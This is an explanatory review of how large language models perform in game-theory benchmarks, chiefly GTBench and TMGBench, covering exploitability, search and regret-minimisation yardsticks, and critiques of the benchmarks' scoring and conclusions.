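# How well large language models play matrix and sequential games

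## Games, best play and how a language model takes part

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its "games" include chess and poker, but also auctions, bargaining and the choice two arrested suspects face about whether to talk. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers do not usually design LLMs for a particular game, but an LLM given the rules and the position in words will reply with a move. Researchers use this ability to test how well LLMs act when other players oppose them or simply pursue their own interests. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for example, combines ten games into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models.

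Games are useful for testing language models because the rules determine who won. For many games, a computer can also work out which moves were right, so researchers can score them without relying on a judge's opinion. The definition of a right move depends on the kind of game, and the differences matter for nearly every result about LLMs.

### Choosing at the same time

In a matrix game, also called a normal-form game, the players choose at the same time and a table gives their payoffs. For example, two players, Row and Column, might each show heads or tails. Each number in the table is the amount Row wins and Column loses.

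| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 2 | 0 |
| Row: tails | 0 | 1 |

The game is zero-sum because Column loses exactly what Row gains. A best response is the action or strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. If Column shows heads, Row's best response is heads. But Column would then switch to tails, Row would switch to tails in response, and Column would go back to heads, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

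The solution is a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose Row shows heads with probability $p$. Row then earns $2p$ on average if Column shows heads and $1-p$ if Column shows tails. Column will pick whichever is smaller, so Row does best by making them equal. Setting $2p = 1-p$ gives $p = 1/3$ and average earnings of 2/3. Similarly, if Column shows heads with probability $q$, Row earns $2q$ on average from heads and $1-q$ from tails. Column keeps the larger of these as low as possible at $q = 1/3$, where both equal 2/3. Row can guarantee 2/3 and Column can prevent anything more, so 2/3 is the value of the game to Row. Row shows heads only one time in three, even though heads has the bigger prize, because if Row showed it more often, Column could hold Row's average below 2/3 by always showing tails.

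These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees the best possible worst-case result, which is why people call it optimal there.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly clash and partly coincide. In the version that Duan and colleagues gave to LLMs, a suspect who testifies against a silent partner goes free while the partner serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years; if both stay silent, each serves one. Testifying is the best response to either choice by the partner, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to testify, although both would prefer that neither did. A model that stays silent has departed from equilibrium, but whether it has played badly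 depends on what the researchers wanted from it.

### How much a strategy can lose

For zero-sum games there is a standard measure of how far a strategy falls short. Exploitability is the amount a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of player $i$ as

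$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy, $b(\pi_i)$ is the opponent's best response to it, $v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$ is what the player then earns on average, and $v_i^*$ is the value of the game to that player. If Row always shows heads, Column's best response is tails, so Row earns 0 and the shortfall is the full 2/3. If Row tosses a fair coin, the worst case is that Column always shows tails, so Row earns 1/2 on average and the shortfall is 1/6. The one-in-three mix has a shortfall of zero. For a pair of strategies, researchers usually report the average of the two players' shortfalls, which is 1/3 if Row always shows heads and Column plays its equilibrium strategy.

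Match results don't always show how bad a strategy is. If Row always plays heads against a Column who follows the equilibrium, Column shows heads a third of the time, so Row earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 on average, the same as with perfect play. Playing more rounds would not reveal that Row's strategy is terrible.

Timbers and colleagues found a less extreme case in Leduc poker, a very small poker game. A program that had learned by trial and error lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent. An opponent playing a best response could win about 2.4 per game from it, averaged over the two seats, slightly more than from a player choosing at random. Timbers and colleagues also point out a weakness in the measure. A strong chess program with one losing line that an opponent could find is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, even though it is a much better player.

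### Moves in sequence, in the open or hidden

A sequential game, or extensive-form game, is played as a series of moves. It can be drawn as a tree in which each fork is a position, each branch is a legal move and each tip is a finished game with its payoffs. Dice rolls and card deals are chance moves. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) treats chance as an extra player who picks branches with fixed probabilities. The paper's software library of games and algorithms underlies GTBench.

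Luck and hidden information are separate features of a game. Chess has neither. The dice game Pig has luck, but both players see every roll. Poker has both luck and hidden cards, so its players act under partial observability, meaning they cannot see everything that matters. Game theorists call this imperfect information, but Duan and colleagues call it incomplete information.

When Row and Column take turns, the result depends on whether the second player can see the first player's move. If Row puts a coin down first, in the open, Column answers with the opposite side and Row earns 0. If Column goes first, Column puts down tails, Row matches it, and Row earns 1. If Row goes first but keeps the coin hidden under a hand, Column learns nothing from going second, and the value of the game is 2/3 again. Lanctot and colleagues use a similar example, rock-paper-scissors played on face-down slips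 of paper, to show that any simultaneous-move game is equivalent to a sequential game with hidden information.

With Row's coin covered, Column faces two possible positions and must treat them alike. The positions a player cannot tell apart when it moves form an information set, and a strategy uses the same move probabilities at every position in the set. In Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck, a player holding the Queen knows only that the opponent has the King or the Jack. The player's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to facts it cannot see, starts at even odds and should shift once the opponent bets or passes.

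### Three ways to compute a yardstick

Minimax is the standard for judging play in small visible games. The program works backwards from the finished games, giving each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. That is the highest value for one player and the lowest for the other. In the open-coin game with Column first, heads leads to 2 for Row and tails to 1, so Column picks tails. A version for games with dice averages over the rolls. When the program can search the whole tree, the answer is exact. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, use minimax this way for tic-tac-toe and for Nim, in which players take matches from piles. They count a move as optimal if minimax could have chosen it, and leave out positions where every legal move is equally good, since play there doesn't separate strong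 players from weak ones.

Connect Four's game tree is large enough that Rada and Lisý use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). MCTS plays out many continuations from the current position, records how they end, and spends more of its later simulations on the moves that have done well so far. It works for large games with no hidden information, but its values are estimates whose quality depends on the number of simulations. With 1,000 simulations per move, the setting Duan and colleagues also chose, it makes many mistakes in Nim. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100 of its Nim games against such an opponent, including the 50 in which MCTS moved second and could have forced a win. Beating MCTS is therefore evidence of skill only to the extent that the particular MCTS opponent plays well.

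Hidden information is a bigger obstacle. Variants of MCTS deal with it by sampling possible hidden cards before each simulation. But Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that standard tree search cannot minimise exploitability in games like poker. The heads-and-tails game illustrates the difficulty, since a search that settles on one "best" side lets Column win.

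For two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, researchers use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). The program plays against itself and keeps a running total of regret for every action at every information set. Regret is how much more that action would have earned than the mix of actions the program actually used. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, kept the totals from falling below zero and found that this version, CFR+, typically needed at most a tenth of the computing time.

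Two rounds of heads and tails show how the rule works. Both players start by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, and Row earns 0.75 on average. Always showing heads would have earned 1, and always showing tails 0.5, so heads has a regret of 0.25 and tails has a regret of −0.25, which CFR+ records as zero. In the second round, Row therefore plays only heads, and Column plays only tails. Row earns nothing, but tails would have earned 1. The regret totals become 0.25 for heads and 1 for tails, so Row next shows heads one time in five. Row's probability of heads keeps swinging, but its average over many rounds approaches one in three.

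*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) reports CFR+ strategies for five small games, with an exploitability of at most 0.013% of the largest payoff. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), CFR+ also allowed researchers in 2015 to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 3 × 10^17 states. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes a later algorithm in the same family that was faster than CFR+ in every game tested. No-limit hold'em, where players may bet any amount, has around 10^160 decision points, which is too many to compute exact exploitability. Researchers can still find a lower bound by building an opponent to exploit the player being evaluated, because a perfect best response would win at least as much as that opponent does. One older method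 gives the opponent a shallow search and some poker rules of thumb. Timbers and colleagues instead trained theirs by trial and error, and tested it on no-limit hold'em with a restricted set of bet sizes. Researchers also run matches against strong programs.

Scoring a player by its distance from a CFR+ strategy also has drawbacks, as Kingston and colleagues acknowledge. A game may have several equilibria, and the program finds only one. A player is also penalised for exploiting a weak opponent. Against a Column who always shows heads, Row collects 2 every round by always showing heads and only 2/3 on average by playing the equilibrium mix, but always showing heads gets the worse score because it is farther from the CFR+ strategy.

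### One turn of a language model player

In GTBench's version of tic-tac-toe, the game engine stores the position and the list of legal moves. A second program, the prompt adapter, converts these into a text prompt with general instructions, the rules, the moves each side has made so far, and the moves now available. It writes the squares as codes, such as C1R2 for the first column and second row. The LLM replies with one of these codes in angle brackets, either at once or after writing out some reasoning, depending on the instructions. The adapter extracts the code, checks it against the legal moves and passes it to the engine, which updates the position and gives the turn to the opponent. PlyBench, which Rada and Lisý built on GTBench in 2026, works in much the same way.

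Engineers call the software around the model its harness. It describes the game to the model, reads the model's answer and supplies any memory or tools. The model has no access to earlier rounds unless the text includes a record of them. Any score therefore reflects the model and harness together, and Kingston and colleagues define the player they test as the model plus its prompts, its answer parser and the setup that runs it.

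A model can make errors when it reads the position, evaluates it, chooses a move or states that move. GTBench's tic-tac-toe and Connect Four prompts make reading the position harder because they list the moves without drawing the board. In one Connect Four game, a model wrote that its opponent had taken the centre column, which was empty. In games with hidden information, reading the position also includes forming a belief about what the model cannot see.

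A model can read a position correctly and still misjudge it. In Nim, the best move normally brings the binary sum (XOR) of the pile sizes to zero. A model in GTBench named this method when it faced piles of 3, 5 and 7, but it computed the sum as 4 instead of 1 and took four matches from the pile of five. Taking one match from any pile would have won.

A model's move may not follow from its reasoning. In Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawn-like pieces, GPT-4 sensibly planned to hold off a frontal attack, then moved a rear piece that could not do so. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between what a model observes and the belief it reports from the gap between that belief and its action. It also identifies a bias towards particular action letters, whatever they stand for. The harness's temperature setting also affects the choice. At temperature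 0, a model gives its most likely reply every time, so the same prompt should always produce the same move. Such a player cannot mix its moves, and in a single round of heads and tails an opponent who knows its choice can hold it to a payoff of 0.

Finally, the model has to state a move that the parser can read and the rules allow. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues report in *AutoHarness* (2026) that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition on Kaggle's Game Arena. Researchers choose what happens after an illegal move, and their choice can change a score a great deal. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model that makes an illegal move forfeits the game. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, forfeited 121 of 160 games before training on the task and none of 154 afterwards. In Lou and colleagues' work, the harness rejects the move and prompts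 the model again with a warning. Duan and colleagues counted only matches in which every move was legal and played more until they had 50. This made little difference for most models, but CodeLlama-34b-Instruct, when told to reason first, completed only 58% of its Breakthrough matches, and the rest did not count towards its score.

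## GTBench: ten games, its scores and its central finding

Duan and colleagues presented GTBench in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers had already tested LLMs in games that depend on conversation and deception, such as Diplomacy and Werewolf. Duan's team worried that a model could get by in those games on fluent language alone, so they chose games with short rules and little or no conversation. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Newer models play some of these games much better, but people still cite the main finding that LLMs fail at games with no luck or hidden information and are competitive in games with luck. The evidence for the second part of that finding is weak.

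### The ten games

| Game | What the players do | Hidden from a player | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Take turns marking a 3 × 3 grid | Nothing | None |
| Connect Four | Drop discs into a seven-column grid | Nothing | None |
| Breakthrough | Race pieces across a board of 3 columns and 8 rows | Nothing | None |
| Nim | Take matches from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7; whoever takes the last one loses | Nothing | None |
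| Pig | Roll a die for points, losing the turn's points on a 1; first to 100 wins | Nothing | Dice |
| Kuhn poker | Bet or pass, holding one card from a deck of three | Opponent's card | The deal |
| Liar's Dice | Make rising claims about two dice, or challenge the last claim | Opponent's die | Dice |
| Blind Auction | Submit one sealed bid; the higher bidder pays its own bid | Opponent's valuation and bid | Valuations |
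| Negotiation | Divide peppers, strawberries and cherries | Opponent's values | Values |
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | Testify or stay silent, round after round | Partner's choice in the current round | None |

Duan and colleagues sort the games by whether information is complete, whether chance is involved, and whether the game is static or dynamic. Their results mostly depend on a simpler split, between the first four games in the table and the other six. They justify the second group by saying that all six involve randomness, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has none. The six also differ a lot in other ways. Pig uses dice but has no hidden information, while the auction and the negotiation depend on private values. The paper uses the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma as an example of a dynamic game in one place and a static game in another. It also says the first player in Nim has an advantage,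 but Rada and Lisý point out that from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 the first player loses against correct play.

Players choose at the same time in only two of GTBench's ten games, the auction and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither directly tests whether a player can randomise, as matching pennies does, so GTBench provides almost no evidence about how well models play matrix games.

### Players and opponents

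The software connects the game engine and prompt adapter to a third part, the participant, which chooses the moves. An LLM participant uses one of four prompting methods. The plain prompt is an instruction to give a move without any explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write down its thoughts about the situation first. Self-consistent chain-of-thought repeats this five times and takes a majority vote on the move. In tree-of-thought, the model generates several candidate lines of thought, votes for the most promising, then generates candidate moves and votes again.

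Duan and colleagues tested these LLMs against a program that picks legal moves at random and against MCTS with 1,000 simulations per move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they replaced MCTS with tit-for-tat, which stays silent in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The LLMs also played each other, mostly with GPT-3.5-turbo, using the plain prompt, as the common opponent. Each pairing played 50 valid matches, with each side moving first in 25. The temperature was 0.2, so the models' choices varied only a little, and replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (word pieces).

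### Normalized Relative Advantage

The benchmark's main score is the Normalized Relative Advantage (NRA). If $f(A,m)$ is what player $A$ scores in match $m$, then

$$\mathrm{NRA}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_m f(A,m) - \sum_m f(B,m)}{\sum_m f(A,m) + \sum_m f(B,m)}.$$

In zero-sum games, $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. In the other games, $f$ is the reward the player earned. An NRA of 1 means that $A$ took everything, −1 means that $B$ did, and 0 means that their totals were equal.

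Suppose a model wins 30 matches and loses 20. Its NRA is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. Its share of wins is 0.6, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50} \approx 0.07$, so a 95% interval for the share runs from about 0.46 to 0.74. The NRA here is twice the share minus one, so its interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.47. The same record could come from two equal players or from a model that wins nearly three matches in four. For evenly matched players, narrowing the NRA's margin of error to ±0.1 takes almost 400 matches.

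Duan and colleagues plot error bars for the six games in the second group, but the bars show how much scores vary between prompting methods, not the sampling error of the 50 matches.

The NRA also depends only on how the two players did relative to each other, so when their interests partly coincide, a model can score higher while earning less. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, with each round's reward set at three minus the years served, a model that always stays silent earns 20, and so does tit-for-tat, for an NRA of 0. A model that always testifies earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. It ends with 12 to tit-for-tat's 9, for a higher NRA of 0.14.

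No strategy can finish behind tit-for-tat. A player who testifies while tit-for-tat stays silent takes the lead, and loses it only by staying silent while tit-for-tat retaliates, which brings the two level again. So every model, including one that chooses at random, must score 0 or somewhat above.

### Results against the programs

In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, every LLM beat the random player comfortably, and GPT-4 with chain-of-thought did best. Duan and colleagues report that every model, with every prompting method, had an NRA of −1 against MCTS. A score of exactly −1 rules out even draws, although a careful player can always draw at tic-tac-toe.

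Fifty matches are enough to support this result, because a model that loses all 50 very probably has a true chance of winning below 6%. MCTS with 1,000 simulations can make occasional mistakes, but the 2024 models failed to take advantage. Part of this result is now out of date. In Rada and Lisý's PlyBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the perfect Nim record mentioned earlier against MCTS with the same number of simulations.

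In the second group, by contrast, the models scored close to 0 against MCTS or tit-for-tat in five of the six games, and GPT-4 outscored MCTS in Kuhn poker. In the sixth game, Liar's Dice, they scored close to −1.

From this, Duan and colleagues concluded in their abstract that LLMs are "competitive in probabilistic gaming scenarios". Their conference slides limit the claim to certain games. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) repeat the broader version in their graduate textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*.

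### Are the models competitive when luck is involved?

Luck pulls the NRA towards 0. In a game where chance alone settles 80% of matches, a player who loses all the others still wins 40% of the total, for an expected NRA of −0.2. Over 50 matches, a typical result is 20 wins and 30 losses, with an NRA interval from −0.47 to 0.07. Because that interval includes 0, the result would not distinguish this player from one as good as its opponent.

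Kuhn poker shows how serious the problem can be, because its equilibrium is known and the calculations are short. Each player is equally likely to be dealt a Jack, Queen or King and puts in one chip, and a bet adds one more. GTBench classes the game as zero-sum, so its scoring rule counts hands won and ignores how many chips change hands. Suppose one player bets or calls at every opportunity and the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. The first player to act has several equilibrium strategies, and this example uses the one that never opens with a bet. When facing a bet, the opponent folds a Jack, calls with a King, and calls with a Queen one time in three.

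- Against a Jack, the constant bettor wins the hand and one chip.
- Against a Queen, it wins one chip two times in three, when the opponent folds. When the opponent calls, the bettor holds a Jack or a King with equal probability, so it wins half of those hands and breaks even in chips.
- Against a King, it loses the hand and two chips.

The constant bettor therefore wins (1 + 5/6 + 0)/3 = 11/18 of the hands, or 61%, for an NRA of 0.22. But it averages (1 + 2/3 − 2)/3 = −1/9 chips per hand, so it loses to a perfect player over time even though its GTBench score is positive. A player who tosses a coin between betting and passing also loses a ninth of a chip per hand on average against this opponent, yet wins about 54% of hands, for an NRA of 0.08. A Kuhn poker score near or slightly above 0 is therefore no evidence that a model understands the game.

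This may also explain how GPT-4 beat MCTS. A search program that tries to win chips will fold weak cards to save them, and the NRA counts every fold as a full loss. A model that folds less often can therefore get a higher NRA without playing better poker.

It is also unclear how good the opponent was. Whitehouse (2014), in a doctoral thesis, developed Information Set MCTS, a family of MCTS variants for games with hidden information. Duan and colleagues don't explain, in their paper or their code's instructions, how their version handles a hidden card or die. It may have searched from the game engine's full record of the position, which would have given it information that a player shouldn't have. Or it may have guessed at what was hidden, which would have been fair, but nothing suggests that it would then have played close to equilibrium.

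If the opponent could see both dice, that would help explain the odd result in Liar's Dice, because it would know whether each claim was true. When it went first, it could make the highest true claim, and the other player would then have to make a false claim or lose a challenge. Seeing the cards in Kuhn poker gives much less of an advantage under GTBench's scoring, since a player who never folds wins at least half the hands on average, even against an opponent who sees both cards. Access to hidden information could therefore explain both the score near −1 in Liar's Dice and the score near 0 in Kuhn poker. But a search program without that access might also have beaten these models at Liar's Dice, so the scores don't prove that the opponent had it.

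Another explanation, from Duan and colleagues, is that models lose at Liar's Dice because the two-player version has so little randomness that it is almost a game of complete information. But a player in Kuhn poker has only two possibilities to consider for the other card, compared with six for the other die in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues count 12 information states in Kuhn poker and 24,576 in the one-die version of Liar's Dice. If having few hidden possibilities made models lose, they should have done worse at Kuhn poker than at Liar's Dice.

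An experiment with temperature gives a further but mixed hint that GTBench's games of chance may be less sensitive to bad moves. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random. When GPT-3.5-turbo at a temperature of 0.8 played itself at 0.2, it scored −0.34 in the deterministic games and 0.02 in the others. CodeLlama-34b-Instruct, a version of Meta's Llama trained further on code, instead did worse in the others (−0.16) than in the deterministic games (−0.10). Each comparison used only 20 matches.

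The near-zero scores in the second group have different explanations. Tit-for-tat guarantees a near-zero score in one game, Kuhn poker's scoring rewards reckless betting, and luck in Pig obscures any difference between the players. The scores don't show that the models played worse than their opponents, or that they played well. A better test would examine individual decisions, as Kingston and colleagues do for Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice by comparing each decision with an equilibrium strategy.

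### Comparing one model with another

MCTS does not play in the matches between LLMs, so what it could see does not affect their results. The table gives average NRAs against GPT-3.5-turbo with the plain prompt, and average Elo ratings for the models that have them.

| Model | Four visible games without chance | Other six games | All ten | Average Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1592 |
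| Llama-3-70b-Instruct | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1577 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | – | 0.00 | 1514 |
| CodeLlama-34b-Instruct | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 1462 |
| Deepseek-Coder-6.7b-instruct | −0.14 | 0.07 | −0.03 | – |
| Deepseek-LLM-67b-chat | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.05 | – |
| Deepseek-LLM-7b-chat | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 | – |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | −0.25 | −0.17 | −0.20 | 1458 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | – | – | 1393 |

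A model's average over ten games, with 50 matches per game, is less noisy than its score on a single game. If every match ended in a win or a loss, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.09 for one model's average and about ±0.12 for the difference between two models. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo is larger than that, but its lead over Llama 3 is not.

Duan and colleagues conclude that training on program code greatly improves strategic reasoning, because code models outscored chat models with more than twice as many parameters. CodeLlama's lead of 0.19 over the larger Llama 2 is good evidence for this, but the DeepSeek code model led the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model by only 0.02. The DeepSeek code model also did much worse than the chat model in the visible games, where careful calculation should matter most. Neither comparison isolates the effect of code, because the models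 also differ in size and in other training.

Leaving out one game can change the ranking. Without Breakthrough, CodeLlama's average rises from −0.01 to 0.08 and GPT-4's falls from 0.13 to 0.11, which puts the small code model just behind the best model in the study. From these averages, CodeLlama must have scored around −0.8 in Breakthrough. Duan's team attribute such failures to the game's more complex rules and larger board, and note that Llama 3 had overcome them.

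Chain-of-thought prompting had little effect on the stronger models. Against GPT-3.5-turbo with the plain prompt, it raised GPT-3.5-turbo's own score from 0.00 to 0.02 and Llama 3's from 0.04 to 0.07, while GPT-4 stayed at 0.13. CodeLlama fell from −0.01 to −0.09. The largest change was Llama 2's drop from −0.10 to −0.23 against GPT-4. Duan and colleagues infer that strong models can use extra reasoning, while weaker ones make more mistakes with it. Llama 2's drop fits that view, but the gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The team also tried five other wordings of the instruction to think first, and GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with each than with the plain prompt.

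Chain-of-thought also made weaker models break the rules more often. With the plain prompt, Llama 2 completed all of its matches in all ten games. When asked to think first, it completed 64% of its Breakthrough matches and 69% of its negotiations. The NRA doesn't account for these incomplete matches. In 2024, chain-of-thought meant asking an ordinary chat model to write a short passage before its move. Developers have since trained models to reason at length, and these results don't apply to those models.

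The Elo ratings come from a system devised for chess. Every model starts at 1500, and a player rated $R_A$ has an expected score against one rated $R_B$ of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each match, a model's rating moves by 20 times the difference between its actual and expected result. GPT-4's 15-point lead over Llama 3 corresponds to an expected score of 52%, and its lead of nearly 200 points over Mistral-7B-Instruct corresponds to 76%. The averages cover only five games: tic-tac-toe, Breakthrough, Blind Auction, Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. Rankings in individual games can differ sharply from the average ranking. CodeLlama had the highest rating in tic-tac-toe and Llama 3 the lowest, and GPT-4 came fourth of six in Kuhn poker.

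### Mistakes and regret

To see why GPT-4 lost, Duan and colleagues read 157 turns it had played with chain-of-thought against MCTS and tit-for-tat. They sorted its mistakes into five kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Factual error: the move does not carry out a reasonable plan | 45.1% |
| Missed endgame: overlooking an immediate win or loss | 33.3% |
| Overconfidence: ignoring a risk | 15.7% |
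| Misreading the position | 9.8% |
| Calculation error | 9.8% |

The shares add up to 114%, so some turns must contain more than one mistake. They match counts of 23, 17, 8, 5 and 5 out of 51, which suggests they are shares of the faulty turns and not of all 157 turns.

A model can miss a very simple endgame. In one tic-tac-toe match, the opponent held two squares of the middle column and the third was empty. The model took a corner instead of blocking, reasoning that it might complete a line of its own later. Planning one move ahead would have shown that the opponent could win on the next turn.

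The overconfidence category is less convincing. Its example is a model that stays silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players stayed silent in the previous round. Against tit-for-tat, silence is the right choice until the last round, because testifying saves one year in prison now but provokes retaliation.

A similar problem affects the benchmark's measure of regret, which compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, CodeLlama had lower regret than GPT-4. Duan and colleagues found that CodeLlama testified much more often. They suggest that training GPT-4 to match human preferences may have made it more moral or more concerned with the joint result.

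But the formula treats each round separately. Testifying always has zero regret, even if it leads to ten rounds of mutual punishment. Joint silence has a regret of 2, although a player who switched to testifying would save only one year under the sentences stated in the prompt. The measure therefore shows how often a model testified, and is not evidence that CodeLlama handled the repeated game better.

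GPT-4 had lower regret than the other models in the auction, but the auction's regret formula is also flawed, at least as printed in the paper. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a player and the opponent bids 5. A bid of 7 wins but overpays by 1, so its regret is 1. The ideal bid of 6 wins at the lowest possible price, but the printed formula gives it a regret of 4, as if the player had lost the item.

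### Prompts, and the suites that followed

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed prompts may have affected the results, and that the games may be too small to separate models of similar skill. The prompts support the first concern. Every game opens with the same instruction, which describes the model as an agent able to "beat the user". That suits Connect Four but is a strange introduction to a negotiation or a test of cooperation. The auction prompt gives winning the item as the model's goal and calls its valuation a budget, without explaining that its profit is the valuation minus the bid. A model that follows this prompt by bidding its whole budget earns nothing. In Kuhn poker, the rules given to the model omit the cost of a bet.

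The later benchmark PlyBench keeps GTBench's adapter and three of its visible games, and adds an opponent that plays perfectly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) classes GTBench among tests of capability on abstract games, and itself examines how safely models act in high-stakes situations with familiar strategic structures.

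## Matrix games: choosing, mixing and predicting the other player

Other studies test models on matrix games much more thoroughly than GTBench does. To play a matrix game well, a player may have to spot an action that is best whatever the other side does, work out an equilibrium, choose at random with the right probabilities, or predict what a particular opponent will do and respond to it. Language models are much better at some of these tasks than at others. Recent reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, can usually solve games with small payoff tables. But even when they calculate the right mixed strategy, they rarely play it without a source of random numbers.

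### Dominant actions and fixed equilibria

An action is dominant if it earns more than the alternatives whatever the other player does, as testifying does in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the equilibria of small games, and in most of these games the equilibrium depends on a dominant action. The benchmark covers every two-by-two game in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. There are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to assign the ranks, and reordering the rows or columns leaves a game unchanged, so 144 types remain. Each type appears once as bare numbers and five times as a story about business, law, transport or a similar subject. GPT-4o wrote the stories and people checked them. The model must name every cell of the table that is a Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, or answer that there is none.

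In 108 of the types, at least one player has a dominant action, so a solver only has to find that action and the other player's best response to it. Eighteen types have two equilibria. In the other 18, the best responses form a cycle, as in the heads-and-tails game, and the right answer is an empty list. A model that could only use dominance could therefore score 75%, and no model has to state a mixed strategy.

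The main score, the perfect accuracy rate, is the share of replies that list exactly the right cells. The inconsistency degree is the average squared gap between how often each cell appears in a model's answers and how often it should. The bias degree compares a model's answers to each game with its answers to the mirror image, in which the two players swap roles, since a consistent solver should give the mirrored answer. The table gives the perfect accuracy rate on the numerical versions, in percent.

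| Model | Prompt asks for an immediate answer | Prompt asks for reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.1 | 98.8 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 98.8 | 97.7 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 52.1 | 80.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 59.4 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 14.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 | 54.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.2 | 34.4 |

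The top three are reasoning models, so the prompt made little difference to them. For most of the others, written reasoning helped far more than it had in GTBench. That makes sense, because a model can check each of the four cells to see whether either player would gain by switching. Models outside the top three did not consistently maintain their accuracy from one story to another.

Wang, Feng and colleagues also gave models several games at once or in a row, and counted a reply as correct only if it got every game right. Even o3-mini often failed as the number of games grew. Some of that decline is expected, since a model that gets 93.4% of single games right would get through ten independent games without an error only about half the time.

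A model that can find a dominant action may still not choose it. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o mini play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. Both copies cooperated in 93 of 100 single-round games and in all 100 rounds of a repeated game. When told that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium, they still both cooperated in 76 of the 100 single-round games, but they both defected in 99 rounds of the repeated game, and their totals there fell from 300 points each to about 100.

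It's unclear whether the model missed that defection was dominant, or noticed and preferred to cooperate. In the repeated game, both players would have done better by taking turns to defect, which would have averaged each of them 5 points a round instead of the 3 from constant cooperation.

### Equilibria with probabilities

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities themselves. Their games are zero-sum, with random whole-number payoffs and no name or story. The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which had to reply with a mixed strategy for each player in a fixed data format. For a payoff table $A$, with Row's mix $p$ and Column's mix $q$, the score starts from the exploitability residual:

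$$\mathrm{Exploit}(A,p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j.$$

The first term is the most Row could earn against $q$. The second is the lowest payoff Column could hold Row to when Row plays $p$. The residual is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, which is twice the average that researchers usually report. Nie and colleagues divide the residual by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, and count a result below 0.10 as a success.

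In the heads-and-tails game, matching on heads pays Row 2 and matching on tails pays 1. If both players show heads half the time, Row could earn 1 by switching to heads, and Column could hold Row to 1/2 by switching to tails. The residual is 1/2, or 0.125 after dividing by 4, so the answer fails. If both show heads 40% of the time, the same switches give 0.8 and 0.6. The residual is then 0.2, or 0.05 after dividing, so the answer passes, although in the exact solution both players show heads one third of the time.

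The residual is also less sensitive to small payoff changes than a comparison with one solver's answer. If no payoff changes by more than $d$, the residual of a given pair of strategies changes by at most $2d$, whereas a solver's answer can change abruptly. In ordinary matching pennies, for example, both players should toss a fair coin however small the stakes. But when the stakes are zero, every strategy is an equilibrium, and a solver may return "always heads".

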